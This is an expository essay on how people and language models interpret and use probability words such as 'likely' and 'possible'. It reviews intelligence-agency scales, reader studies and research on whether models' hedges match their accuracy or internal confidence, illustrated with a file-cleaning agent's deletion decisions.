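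### Likelihood and confidence are different things

Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. Likelihood is about the event, such as whether one country will invade another, while confidence is about the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering how good their information is, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex or fast-moving the situation is.

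A single hedge doesn't separate how likely a claim is from how much evidence the estimate rests on. Suppose the cleaning agent calls two folders "probably unused" because it gives each an 80% chance of being unused. It has read every access record for the first folder, and the remaining doubt is about something no record could settle. For the second, it has only looked at the folder's name.

At the stakes that Ana and Ben faced (a gain of 1 point or a loss of 3), deleting either folder immediately is worth 0.2 points. But suppose the access records would show whether the folder that the agent has barely examined is in use. The agent could read them and delete the folder only if it is unused, which has an 80% chance. That plan is worth 0.8 points minus any penalty for reading, so it is better than deleting immediately if the penalty is less than 0.6 points. The agent has nothing left to read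 about the other folder. A program that receives only the hedge can't determine which folder to check further.

Likelihood and confidence aren't fully independent, though. A 2019 paper that ODNI released in 2024 gives the example of an analyst who writes that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow but reports low confidence in that judgment. The paper calls this nonsensical, presumably because evidence too weak to trust can't justify near-certainty.

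According to the same paper, the separation has worked poorly in practice. Agencies used different criteria for the three confidence levels, analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default, and the 2015 rule about separate sentences didn't end the confusion. Adding a confidence label to an agent's hedges would probably have the same problems unless someone defined the criteria for each label.

### Do readers follow the official meanings?

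In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested the US scale on 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Each person read eight statements from US intelligence reports, two for each of the phrases "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". After each statement, they gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability its author had in mind.

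The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. The first saw only the words. The second could click a link to the official table, and the third could hover over a phrase to see its range in a pop-up. The fourth saw the range in brackets in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
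|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to table | 39% | 64% |
| Tooltip | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the tooltip had little effect, partly because people ignored them. Only 47% of the group with the link clicked on it, and those who did typically looked up two of the eight statements. Even among people who used an aid at least once, the overlap was only 44% for the link and 49% for the tooltip.

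The overlap figures understate how well readers understood the terms. Wintle and colleagues divided the overlap between the reader's range and the official range by the total span of the two. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–70% is entirely within the official 55–80%, but scores only 10/25, or 40%. The share of best estimates inside the official range avoids this problem, and by that measure people who saw only words were right more often than not. Even when the range was printed in front of readers, nearly one in five best estimates fell outside it.

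Readers of the IPCC's reports did worse. Wintle and colleagues summarise a study by Budescu and colleagues in which only 21% of people's best estimates fell inside the official range when they saw words alone. The figure was 19% when they had access to the table and 30% when the range was given in brackets. The average reading of "likely" was 54%, although the IPCC means more than 66%. The overlapping ranges probably contributed, since many readers wouldn't guess that ">66%" extends to 100%. Readers' beliefs about climate change also affected the numbers they gave.

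A 2021 experiment with about 1,200 people in the US and Canada added a group that received only numbers. Everyone first saw a NATO scale of probability terms. The scale defines "likely" as 60–90% and "unlikely" as 10–40%, but some people in the words-only group saw a version without the numbers. Participants then read a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians in words, in numbers or in both. Numbers alone worked as well as numbers with words, and both worked much better than words alone. Although the words-only group had just seen the scale, their median readings of "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%.

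The wording of the forecast may have made this result more extreme. It gave the chance that *half* of the civilians would survive (or die), and some people may have answered 50% because they were thinking of "half". But the participants who received numbers also read about half of the civilians, and they rarely made that mistake.

Professional training doesn't solve the problem either. The weather forecasters dropped their official definitions when the subject wasn't weather, reading "chance" as a probability of 0.39 for a sprained ankle and 0.18 for a severe reaction to a flu shot. An agent that deletes files, books travel and answers medical questions would need the words on its list to keep the same meaning across all three tasks.

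### Lists built from readers' own judgments

If readers won't learn the official meanings, an organisation could adopt the readers' meanings instead. Ho and colleagues tried this with the IPCC's four most common phrases. They built two lists from the numbers that several hundred Americans had given for each phrase.

One list used only people's best estimates and put the boundary between two phrases where the distributions of estimates crossed. The other used membership functions, the curves that show how well each probability fits a phrase, and assigned each probability to the phrase with the highest average score. On this second list, "very likely" means 75–100%, "likely" 40–75%, "unlikely" 15–40% and "very unlikely" 0–15%.

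The researchers then checked how often the best estimates of British and Australian readers fell inside each list's ranges.

| Readers | IPCC list | List from best estimates | List from membership functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | 27% | 44% | 50% |
| Australian | 25% | 41% | 45% |

The paper's text gives somewhat lower averages for the new lists, 40% and 43%. The readers had been able to consult the IPCC's table, which should have favoured the IPCC's list. Wider ranges don't explain much of the improvement, since the four ranges add up to 100 percentage points on each new list and about 87 on the IPCC's. But at least half of the estimates still fell outside the new lists' ranges, because no single list can match readers who disagree. The better fit also has a drawback, since an event can now be called "likely" when its probability is only 40%.

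Ho and colleagues repeated the exercise with intelligence analysts, building lists from the judgments of 34 Canadians and testing them on 27 Britons. Both samples were small, but the membership-function list captured 79% of the British analysts' readings, far more than Britain's own official list (56%) or the American one (53%).

When the Canadian analysts judged the words for themselves, they also drew almost no distinction between "very likely" and "almost certainly". The best-fitting probability averaged 82.9% for the first phrase and 83.5% for the second. Directive 203 puts the border between these phrases at 95%, which makes it the most important border on the scale for software that may take a risky action only above 95%.

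### Are the lists worth having?

The best argument for a standard list is that it makes forecasts checkable. Nobody could have graded the 1951 estimate, because "serious possibility" was compatible with any outcome and almost any odds. If an agency defines "likely" as 55–80%, it can collect all its "likely" forecasts and count how many came true. A list also discourages evasive sentences. The UK government wants its yardstick to stop analysts from writing that if one thing happened, another "might" follow, which implies a judgment without giving one.

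Software would also avoid the main fault of the readers in these experiments, because a program can look up the official range every time. Getting writers to stick to the official list is harder, and these experiments tested only whether readers recover the official meaning. Teigen points out that the IPCC's reports keep using words such as "can" and "could" that aren't on the list.

Critics of the lists mostly argue for using numbers instead. A list with seven bands loses information, because some forecasters of political events can reliably distinguish nine to twelve levels of probability, according to research that Wintle and colleagues cite. A range in brackets can also mislead. Someone who reads "likely (55–80%)" may think that the analyst can't narrow the probability any further, when the analyst believes it is 78% and the range only defines the word. Teigen adds that the lists seem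 to assume every question has two possible answers. In a raffle where everyone holds one ticket, each person has an "even chance" of winning, but that chance is far below 50%.

Defenders of words reply that most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data, so "78%" would look more precise than it is. That is a fair worry about human readers, but the experience of one Canadian intelligence unit suggests they can adapt. From 2004 to 2011, the unit added numbers to its phrases, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues report that the staff resisted at first, then got used to the numbers and paid more attention to the judgments behind them. A program is even less likely to give a number too much weight because it looks precise.

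### Why 55–80% can't settle a decision at 75%

Suppose the agent uses "likely" exactly as Directive 203 defines it, and the program looks up the corresponding range, 55–80%. The stakes are again a gain of 1 point or a loss of 3, so the action threshold is 75%.

At the bottom of the band, deleting is worth 0.55 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.8 points. At the top, it is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2. The official definition covers both cases, so the program can't use it to decide whether to delete.

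The problem arises at other thresholds too. A probability of p justifies acting only if the loss L is at most p/(1 − p). Applying this to the ends of each band gives the following limits.

| Phrase | Band | Acting is right throughout the band if L is below | Holding back is right throughout the band if L is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 55–80% | 1.2 | 4 |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 4 | 19 |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 19 | 99 |

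For nearly every loss between 1.2 and 99 times the gain, one of the three phrases doesn't settle whether to act. Adding more phrases would narrow the range of losses over which each phrase leaves the decision open, but together those ranges would still cover the same losses.

Taking the middle of the band doesn't solve the problem. The middle of the "likely" band is 67.5%, at which deleting loses 0.3 points on average, so the program would not delete. That is correct if the agent's "likely" cases are spread evenly across the band. But if most of them are close to 78%, deleting gains about 0.12 points on average in those cases, and the program should delete.

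As with Ana and Ben, the right choice depends on how often this agent's "likely" cases turn out well. The average rate is enough, because the value of deleting rises linearly with the probability. No official list contains that rate, so someone has to record each "likely" and how it turned out. The DIA failed to keep up such records in the 1970s.

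## Do language models read probability words as people do?

A program needs a provisional number for "likely" until someone has recorded how often the cases an agent calls "likely" turn out well. One easy way to get that number is to ask a language model. Agents also have to interpret other people's hedges, such as "probably unused" in a colleague's email about a folder. Interpreting hedges well is a different skill from using them well, since a model could interpret "likely" as most people do and still attach it to the wrong answers.

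### Eleven phrases and nineteen models

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave 19 models much the same survey that researchers have given people since the 1960s. The models ranged from small ones such as Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model saw 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", one at a time and without context, and had to reply with a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt explained what 0, 50 and 100 meant, because some models had read the scale backwards in early trials. Each model answered 10 times per expression, and the researchers compared the averages with Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people.

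The models ranked the words in the same order as people did. They agreed almost perfectly with people, and with each other, on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". "Possible" was again the exception, with the models averaging about 51 and people about 37. The models also disagreed with each other more on "possible" than on any other word.

On the remaining words, the models' numbers were generally a little higher than people's. The size of this difference can be worked out from figures that Petridis and colleagues give for pairs of opposites. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their average numbers would add up to 100.

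| Pair | Sum for people | Sum for models | Models' average excess per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible / certain | 98 | 99.9 | 1.0 |
| Very unlikely / very likely | 93 | 95.7 | 1.4 |
| Improbable / probable | 84 | 91.3 | 3.6 |
| Unlikely / likely | 85 | 95.7 | 5.4 |

The last column is half the difference between the two sums. Even for "unlikely" and "likely", the models are only about 5 points above people on average.

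The models also read probability words more coherently than people do. "Likely unused" and "unlikely to be in use" should mean nearly the same thing. But by people's average readings, a folder described as "unlikely to be in use" has a 15-point higher chance of being unused than one described as "likely unused". For the models, the difference is only 4 points.

The upward shift can make an agent bolder or more cautious, depending on the sentence. A model that reads "likely" too high will be too willing to delete a folder that is "likely unused", but if it reads "unlikely" too high, it will be too reluctant to delete one that is "unlikely to be in use". Petridis and colleagues suspected that the shift was larger for negative words, but the difference averaged only 2.1 points and was not statistically significant when they asked models to explain their answers.

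Asking for a three- or four-sentence explanation made most models' numbers steadier from one try to the next, but it increased the differences between models and didn't remove the upward shift. It also caused some strange errors. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes put "impossible" near 0, sometimes at 50 and once at 90. GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" a 1 because it was estimating how often the text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing. Several of the larger models, which were steady on nearly every other word, became less steady on "possible", perhaps because explaining brought out both of the meanings people give it.

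A developer who asks for an explanation will therefore usually get a more repeatable number, but not a more accurate one. The experiment used only one wording for each prompt, so some of the shift could come from that wording. The human averages come from studies published by 1990, and people may interpret probability words differently now.

### From a number to a word and back

If a model uses hedges as well as reading them, the two directions should agree. Petridis and colleagues tested this as follows:

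1. They drew a number from 0 to 100 at random, say 83, and asked the model for a word or short phrase that described this probability.
2. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked what probability it stood for.
3. They recorded the gap between the two numbers. If the phrase was "very likely" and the model read it as 90, the error was 7 points.

They did this 150 times per model. A model that ignored the phrase and always answered 50 would have an average error of 25. A model that uses only a few different values can't reach zero error either, because it has to round. With k evenly spaced values, each covers a range of 100/k points. The average distance from the middle of a range is a quarter of its width, so rounding alone gives an average error of 25/k.

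| Model | Different values used | Lowest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

Four of the 19 models did worse than always answering 50. For one of them, Mistral-7B, the researchers couldn't distinguish the results from random pairings of its inputs and outputs. Larger models seem to do much better. The error was 4.6 for GPT-5, 9.0 for GPT-5.4 mini and 26.8 for GPT-5.4 nano. A developer who uses a very small model to translate hedges in order to save money may therefore get nearly useless numbers.

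Some models also chose phrases inconsistently in the first step. When given the same number five times, Gemma 4 8B produced about three different phrases on average, while GPT-5.4 nearly always produced the same one.

A model that calls a 40% chance "likely" and then reads "likely" as 40% has zero error on this test, even though it uses the word oddly. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, compared models' word choices with an outside standard. They showed nine models 100 estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis. The models had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

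GPT-5.4 did very well on likelihood. It chose the same phrase every time it saw the same estimates, and its phrases became stronger almost exactly in step with the probability. On average, the probability was 8 points from the midpoint of the published range for the phrase it chose. Most of the other models, which were generally much smaller, were off by 24 to 41 points, and their phrases were consistently too strong for the probability.

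All nine models were much worse at describing how certain a prediction was than at describing likelihood. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored them from 0 to 1, mainly on whether the phrases followed the order of the underlying numbers, with a penalty for phrases a model never used. They call this score "calibration", but it is closer to a measure of ranking. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but 0.37 for certainty, where no model scored above 0.40. The models mostly used "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", even when the prompt gave them the summary figures directly.

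The certainty test may be unfair, however. For an event with a 50% chance, the standard deviation of the estimates ranged only from about 1.6 to 7 points. None of those predictions could fairly be called "completely uncertain", so a sensible person might also have used only a few of the phrases. When the researchers scored the answers against the variance of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood. This matters because an agent needs to know whether an 80% estimate rests on good evidence before it can decide whether to look further.

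### Close to human norms, or significantly different?

Some researchers report that language models read probability words much as people do, while others report significant differences, even when studying the same model, GPT-4.

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared five models with 123 people who answered an online survey about 17 phrases. GPT-4's median for "likely" was 15 points higher than people's. In *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, Kejriwal (2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for 80% while a reader takes it to mean about 65%. In the 2024 preprint, GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 phrases and GPT-4 on 12. Ballon, in *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, reports significant differences for 13 phrases in the final version, published in *npj Complexity* in 2026.

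A 15-point gap can change a decision. At Ana and Ben's stakes, the action threshold was 75%, so a program should delete a "likely unused" folder if "likely" means 80% but not if it means 65%.

Other studies suggest that some models read probability words much as people do. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked 94 people and 10 models to read sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and estimate, in steps of 5 points, how probable Maria thought it was. On average, GPT-4's answers fell on exactly the same step as 24.4% of people's answers, compared with 17.6% for a typical person's. Seven of the 10 models agreed with people's answers significantly better than individual people did. Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic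 phrases*, tested 23 phrases in a coordination game. Belem and colleagues report that Maloney's team found GPT-4 differed from people about as much as people differ from each other, or less.

The models in these three studies are now old, but the conflict between the results is still instructive because it comes mostly from differences in what the researchers measured.

Tang and colleagues tested whether models' readings differed from people's by more than chance would explain, but even a small difference can pass that test. GPT-3.5's median for "probable" differed significantly from people's, though by only 5 points. ERNIE-4, a Chinese model, differed significantly from people on 12 of the 17 phrases, but a measure of the divergence between the whole distributions was low for 16 of the 17.

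Belem and colleagues' test is easy to do well on because people disagree so much with each other. Their score rewards giving the most popular answer. Someone who always did so would match 27.6% of people's answers, far more than a typical person does. GPT-4 scored well because its answers varied less than people's and stayed near the middle of the human range, but it did not reproduce people's disagreements.

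Groups of people also differ in how they read probability words. In figures that a later paper takes from Belem and colleagues' human data, "likely" means 80%, the same number that seems far too high compared with the answers of Tang and colleagues' respondents. "Possible" means 60% in those figures, but Mosteller and Youtz's average for it is about 37%. Models in Petridis and colleagues' survey gave it 51, which lies between the two. Some of the gap may come from comparing different kinds of average, but a model can hardly match a single human reading of a word when groups of people differ by 15 or 20 points.

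*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports substantial differences, which makes the conflict look even sharper, but those differences are in the hedges that models attach to their own answers.

The results suggest that large models read most probability words within about 5 percentage points of the average person, with bigger gaps for a few words such as "possible". A large model is therefore a cheap substitute for a survey of readers, but it shares the survey's main weakness, since the average reading of "likely" couldn't settle whether Ana or Ben was right about the folder. A model that consistently answers 80% doesn't even show that they would disagree.

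The substitute is also less reliable in other languages, at least for older models. Tang and colleagues found that GPT-4's median for "we doubt" differed by 40 points between English and Chinese prompts. When the sentence contained "he" or "she", the GPT models' answers varied less, and for some phrases they were the same in every context. Which of the two pronouns appeared made almost no difference.

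### When the model already has an opinion

Belem and colleagues deliberately chose Maria's boss's pets because neither a person nor a model can know anything about them. They then turned easy trivia questions into 60 statements, some true and some false, that readers could judge for themselves, such as "the capital city of Peru is Lima". They still asked how probable the speaker thought each statement was, so its truth shouldn't have affected the answer.

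Whether a statement was true affected how the models read its hedge. Six of the better models gave the same hedge a number that was 7 points lower on average when the statement was false. People showed a much smaller difference. The effect varied a lot between words, with a reported gap of 49.5 points for "possible" but a gap close to 5.7 points in most models for "uncertain". On another 400 statements from school science questions, nine of the 10 models showed the effect, with gaps of about 6 to 17 points.

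The bias can also affect what a model writes. In June 2024, the researchers asked ChatGPT for headlines about two invented studies whose authors considered a claim "probable". ChatGPT used "conclude" for the claim that human activity drives climate change, but "suggest" and "possible link" for the claim that early vaccination raises the risk of autism.

ChatGPT's task was to describe what the scientists believed, even if many readers would prefer the cautious headline about vaccines. It's reasonable to doubt a claim that contradicts good evidence, but a reader should work out what the speaker meant before weighing it against other evidence. Otherwise the reader's own opinion counts twice, once in interpreting the hedge and again in deciding what to believe.

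In the cleaning agent, this bias would do the most harm when a hedged warning contradicts the agent's conclusion, because that is when the warning is most valuable. Suppose the agent has concluded that a folder is unused, and an administrator writes "it's possible that payroll still needs it". A model with this bias would read "possible" as a lower probability because it disagrees with the warning. The same could happen with a warning from another model.

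Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer models. Petridis and colleagues deliberately tested probability words without attaching them to statements, so their good results for GPT-5.5 don't show whether the bias has gone away.

### Do models' choices follow their readings?

A model might give a sensible number for "likely" when asked but treat the word differently when making a choice. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this with gambles in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*.

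The researchers first inferred the probability a model attached to each hedge, without asking it for a number. The model chose between a prize with a stated chance, say 60%, and the same prize with a "likely" chance. They varied the percentage until the model picked each option half the time. If that happened at 80%, the model was treating "likely" as 80%. The models ranked the hedges in much the same order, and the probabilities roughly matched people's.

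An earlier attempt with longer phrases went badly. Qwen2.5-7B preferred a 15% chance of winning $100 to a gamble that was "extremely certain" to pay $100.

The researchers then took 35 pairs of gambles from an economics experiment and had each model choose 256 times in each pair, first with numerical probabilities and then with hedges that matched those numbers for that model. They used the choices to estimate how the model treated risk, probabilities and losses. One estimate was loss aversion, where a value of 2 means a loss weighs twice as much as an equal gain. If a hedge stood for its number, the estimates should have stayed about the same when one replaced the other.

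The risk estimates changed little in most models, but the loss and probability estimates often changed a lot. The table shows the loss aversion of Qwen2.5-32B, the largest of the five models with tabulated results for hedges.

| How the gambles stated the chances | Loss aversion | Average prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in both options | 1.21 | 0.16 |
| Hedges in the safer option | 0.95 | 0.13 |
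| Hedges in the riskier option | 2.01 | 0.22 |
| Hedges in both options | 1.82 | 0.26 |

The prediction error measures how badly the fitted choice model predicts how often the language model picks the safer option. Wang and colleagues treat a fit as unreliable if this error is above 0.20, which rules out the two largest changes. The smaller change, from 1.21 to 0.95, is within the limit. It means that losses counted for more than gains when the probabilities were given as numbers, but for about the same when the safer option used hedges.

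The researchers also matched hedges to numbers imperfectly. The two chances in a gamble have to add up to 100%, but a model's readings of two hedges usually don't. If it read them as 30% and 90%, for example, the researchers rescaled them to 25% and 75%. The model may not have done the same, so some of the change in its choices could come from this mismatch. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, whereas an agent deciding whether to delete files could normally reason before acting.

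There was no human comparison either. People also ranked gambles differently when words replaced numbers, giving more weight to the prizes and less to the probabilities, so models may share some of this instability with people.

Still, the result is a reason to separate interpreting a hedge from acting on it. If a developer passes "likely unused" to a model and asks whether to delete, the wording may affect the choice even when the model interprets "likely" reasonably. Ordinary code can instead convert the phrase to a number and compare it with the action threshold. The wording can then affect the decision only through that number, which the developer can check and correct.

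## Do a model's own hedges show how often it is right?

Duan and colleagues fitted a value to each hedge using how often models' answers were right. These values differed systematically from what people mean by the same words.

That doesn't have to be a problem for software. Suppose a model writes "perhaps" on answers that are right 90% of the time. Most people would find that odd, but a program could record 90% as the accuracy for "perhaps" and use it from then on. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) make this argument for models in general in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*. They point out that people don't agree on what hedges mean either, so a model can use hedges in its own way and still be useful, provided it does so consistently.

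This would be convenient for a developer, who could keep one tally of right and wrong answers for each hedge and use it for all the agent's tasks. But it only works if answers with a given hedge are right as often on new tasks as on old ones.

### Tallies that stop working on new questions

Liu and colleagues tested seven models on seven datasets covering general knowledge, common sense, school maths, medicine and law. They prompted each model to give an answer and one hedge that reflected its confidence. For each model and dataset, they calculated hedge accuracy, the share of answers with a given hedge that were right.

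They then used that figure as the model's confidence whenever the same hedge appeared on new questions from the same dataset or a different one. For comparison, they also asked the models for a confidence percentage. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points.

| Model | Hedges, same dataset | Hedges, another dataset | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10.6 | 24.8 | 24.5 |
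| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1 | 16.0 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.8 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 8.6 | 11.8 | 7.6 |
| *Average of all seven models* | 8.2 | 17.7 | 16.6 |

Within a dataset, the hedge tallies were more accurate than the models' stated percentages for every model except GPT-4o. But the comparison favours the hedges, because they were converted with a table fitted to thousands of earlier answers, while the percentages were used unadjusted. On other datasets, the tallies' average error more than doubled and their advantage disappeared.

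An error of 18 points can reverse a decision. With Ana and Ben's action threshold of 75%, a program that relied on a tally of 85% for "probably" would delete, even if the true rate on the new task were only 67%.

Even within a dataset, the tallies were less accurate when the questions were mixed. The average error was 6 to 10 points for the maths, medical and legal datasets, but 16 points for MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. An agent with varied tasks, such as cleaning disks and answering email, is probably closer to MMLU.

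### Why the order of the hedges changed too

Some of the shift between datasets comes from difficulty. Suppose that on every task, a model writes "probably" on 30% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. On an easy task, where the model gets 90 of 100 questions right, "probably" appears on 27 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so its hedge accuracy is 82%. On a hard task, where the model gets 50 of 100 right, the word appears on 15 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so its hedge accuracy is 33%.

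Liu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Answers containing a given hedge were generally more accurate on datasets where the model was more accurate overall (the average correlation was 0.76).

But difficulty alone would not change the order of the hedges. In the example, the odds that a "probably" answer is right are always half the odds for the task as a whole (4.5 to 1 when the task's odds are 9 to 1, and 1 to 2 when they are 1 to 1). Every other hedge would have its own fixed multiplier, so a harder task would lower the odds for all of them by the same factor.

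The order of the hedges hardly carried over from one dataset to another. Liu and colleagues compared the rankings on pairs of datasets, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.21, and the best model reached only 0.37. Even between an easy and a hard set of maths problems, the two models tested reached only 0.38 and 0.26.

One reason is that the hedges' accuracies lay close together, so small changes can reorder them. Within a dataset, their standard deviation was typically about a fifth of their average, or 14 points if the average is 70%. Chance also matters because the accuracy of a hedge that appears only ten times is uncertain by about 23 points. But when Liu and colleagues dropped every hedge with fewer than 100 uses, the average correlation was still only 0.21. The remaining explanation is that the models used the words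 differently, and Liu and colleagues think a model's preference for particular hedges shifts with the kind of question.

They also fault the models for very rarely using hedges with an accuracy below 10%. That seems harsh, because a model that assigns its own answer to a yes-or-no question less than a 10% chance of being right should give the other answer.

### Do hedges at least match the model's own confidence?

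Accuracy may be an unfair test of a model's hedging vocabulary. A model could consistently use "probably" for a certain level of internal confidence and still fail the test if that confidence were misplaced on some tasks.

Liu and Cohan (a different Liu) therefore replaced accuracy with sampling consistency. They had 13 models, from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer questions from 11 datasets. The models were told to hedge precisely, with at most one hedge per sentence. Liu and Cohan took a sentence's sampling consistency as the model's internal confidence in it. For each model and dataset, they averaged this confidence over all the sentences with a given hedge.

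They summarised the results with seven measures.

| What they measured | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|
| Gap between a sentence's internal confidence and its hedge's average, same dataset | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| The same gap, with the hedge's average taken from another dataset | 0.12 to 0.29 |
| How much one hedge's average varies between datasets (standard deviation ÷ mean) | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| How much different hedges' averages vary within a dataset (standard deviation ÷ mean) | 0.08 to 0.29 |
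| Correlation between the order of the hedges on two datasets | 0.32 to 0.90 |
| Correlation between hedges' averages and accuracy, across datasets | 0.07 to 0.70 |
| Correlation between hedges' averages and faithful calibration, across datasets | −0.66 to 0.68 |

The third and fourth rows are the strongest evidence against a private vocabulary. In 12 of the 13 models, internal confidence varied more between datasets for the same hedge than between different hedges within one dataset. For these models, the task is a better guide to the internal confidence behind a sentence than the hedge is.

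The problem is still clear in Qwen3-32B, the one exception. These are its averages for four hedges on four datasets: SimpleQA (hard factual questions), HaluEval (spotting made-up claims), MMLU and SciQ (science exam questions).

| Hedge | SimpleQA | HaluEval | MMLU | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Presumably | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Might | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
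| Possibly | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

A model's internal confidence is much higher when it says "possibly" on a science question than when it says "probably" on a hard factual one. On SimpleQA, its confidence is even slightly higher with "might" than with "probably".

A model's internal confidence in a single sentence can also be far from the average for the hedge it used. GPT-5 wrote that it was "not completely sure" who wrote the first episode of *Lost*, but its internal confidence in the names it gave was 0.80, compared with an average of 0.26 for that hedge on the same dataset.

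The compressed range makes some models look better than they are. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest gap across datasets (0.12), but its hedges also all had nearly the same average. When all the words mean about the same thing, it's easy to predict what any of them will mean on the next task, but the signal is flat, as in the five-folder example.

The hedges aren't completely interchangeable. In larger models, the hedges' averages tended to form several distinct clusters, so these models may have a few coarse levels of doubt, with many words for each.

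### Why the two studies disagree about ranking

Liu and Cohan's results on the order of hedges at first look much better than those of Liu and colleagues. Eleven of the 13 models had a rank correlation of at least 0.68.

Most of that stability comes from sentences with no hedge. The researchers had ranked "no hedge" alongside the hedging words. When they removed it, the correlation fell in 11 models, including from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5 and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash. The median correlation fell from 0.77 to 0.39.

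Because the rankings are short, a single item that keeps its rank can raise the correlation substantially. Suppose "probably" and "might" swap places between two datasets, while unhedged sentences rank first in both. The rank correlation across all three items is 0.5, which looks like moderate agreement, but it falls to −1 when the unhedged sentences are removed.

Liu and colleagues also gave unhedged answers their own category, so this can't fully explain the difference between the studies. But their prompt required a hedge in every answer, which presumably made unhedged answers rarer and a weaker sign of high confidence.

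Liu and colleagues also measured accuracy, which is noisier than internal confidence. An answer is either right or wrong, so with ten uses and a true accuracy of 70%, a hedge's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 14 points. Internal confidence varies less from one sentence to the next. For "probably" on SimpleQA, its standard deviation in Qwen3-32B was 0.16, which gives a standard error of about 5 points for ten sentences. This noise pushes rank correlations toward zero. Liu and colleagues also used older models.

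So the two studies disagree less than it seems from their headline figures. Without unhedged sentences, the newer models' median of 0.39 is close to the older models' best result. In either case, a developer could not rely on two hedges keeping the same order from one task to the next.

### A score for faithful hedging

The private-vocabulary tests do not account for what the words mean to people. Conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG) measures how well a model's hedges, as people would ordinarily read them, match its internal confidence. Each answer first gets a *MetaFaith* score, which is 1 minus the gap between how decisive the wording sounds and the model's internal confidence, as measured by sampling consistency. The researchers then sort the answers into ten bands by internal confidence, average the scores within each band, and average the bands with equal weight.

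The equal weighting stops a model from scoring well just because its confidence is usually high. Suppose a model's answers always sound completely certain, and its internal confidence is 0.95 for 90 answers and 0.15 for the other ten. The plain average of the scores is 0.87, although none of the ten low-confidence answers is hedged. Weighting the two confidence bands equally lowers the score to 0.55. If the answers were spread over all ten bands, the score would be 0.5.

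Yona and colleagues take a score of 0.5 to mean that a model's expressed doubt is unrelated to its internal confidence. They report that the leading models of 2026 typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, which they call weak alignment.

The 0.5 baseline only suits models that nearly always sound sure. A model that described every answer as 50% likely to be right would be off by 0.25 on average, so it would score 0.75, higher than the leading models, even though its hedges would convey no information. A good cMFG score is therefore meaningful only if the hedges vary.

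Models that write out long reasoning before they answer don't seem to be much better. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) used a variant of cMFG that covers only the range of confidence a model shows. Most scores were between 0.64 and 0.78. For the same text, scores were highest when the researchers estimated internal confidence from token probabilities and lowest when they estimated it from sampling.

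One of these models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, sounded about equally decisive on two tests where its accuracy differed widely. Its average decisiveness was 0.67 on a set of legal tasks, where it got 76% right, and 0.68 on Humanity's Last Exam, where it got 6% right.

Gani and colleagues also compared two small models with versions trained on long worked solutions to maths and science problems. The training added hesitation and self-correction to the models' reasoning but hardly changed their internal confidence. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while an estimate of its confidence from its internal activity rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. A program that checks an agent's reasoning for signs of doubt could wrongly treat this hesitation as real uncertainty.

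### When a model keeps giving the same wrong answer

Sampling consistency doesn't detect errors that a model repeats, which affects both cMFG and Liu and Cohan's averages. A model that is wrong in the same way every time, like the agent that read the wrong server's records, gets the highest confidence score.

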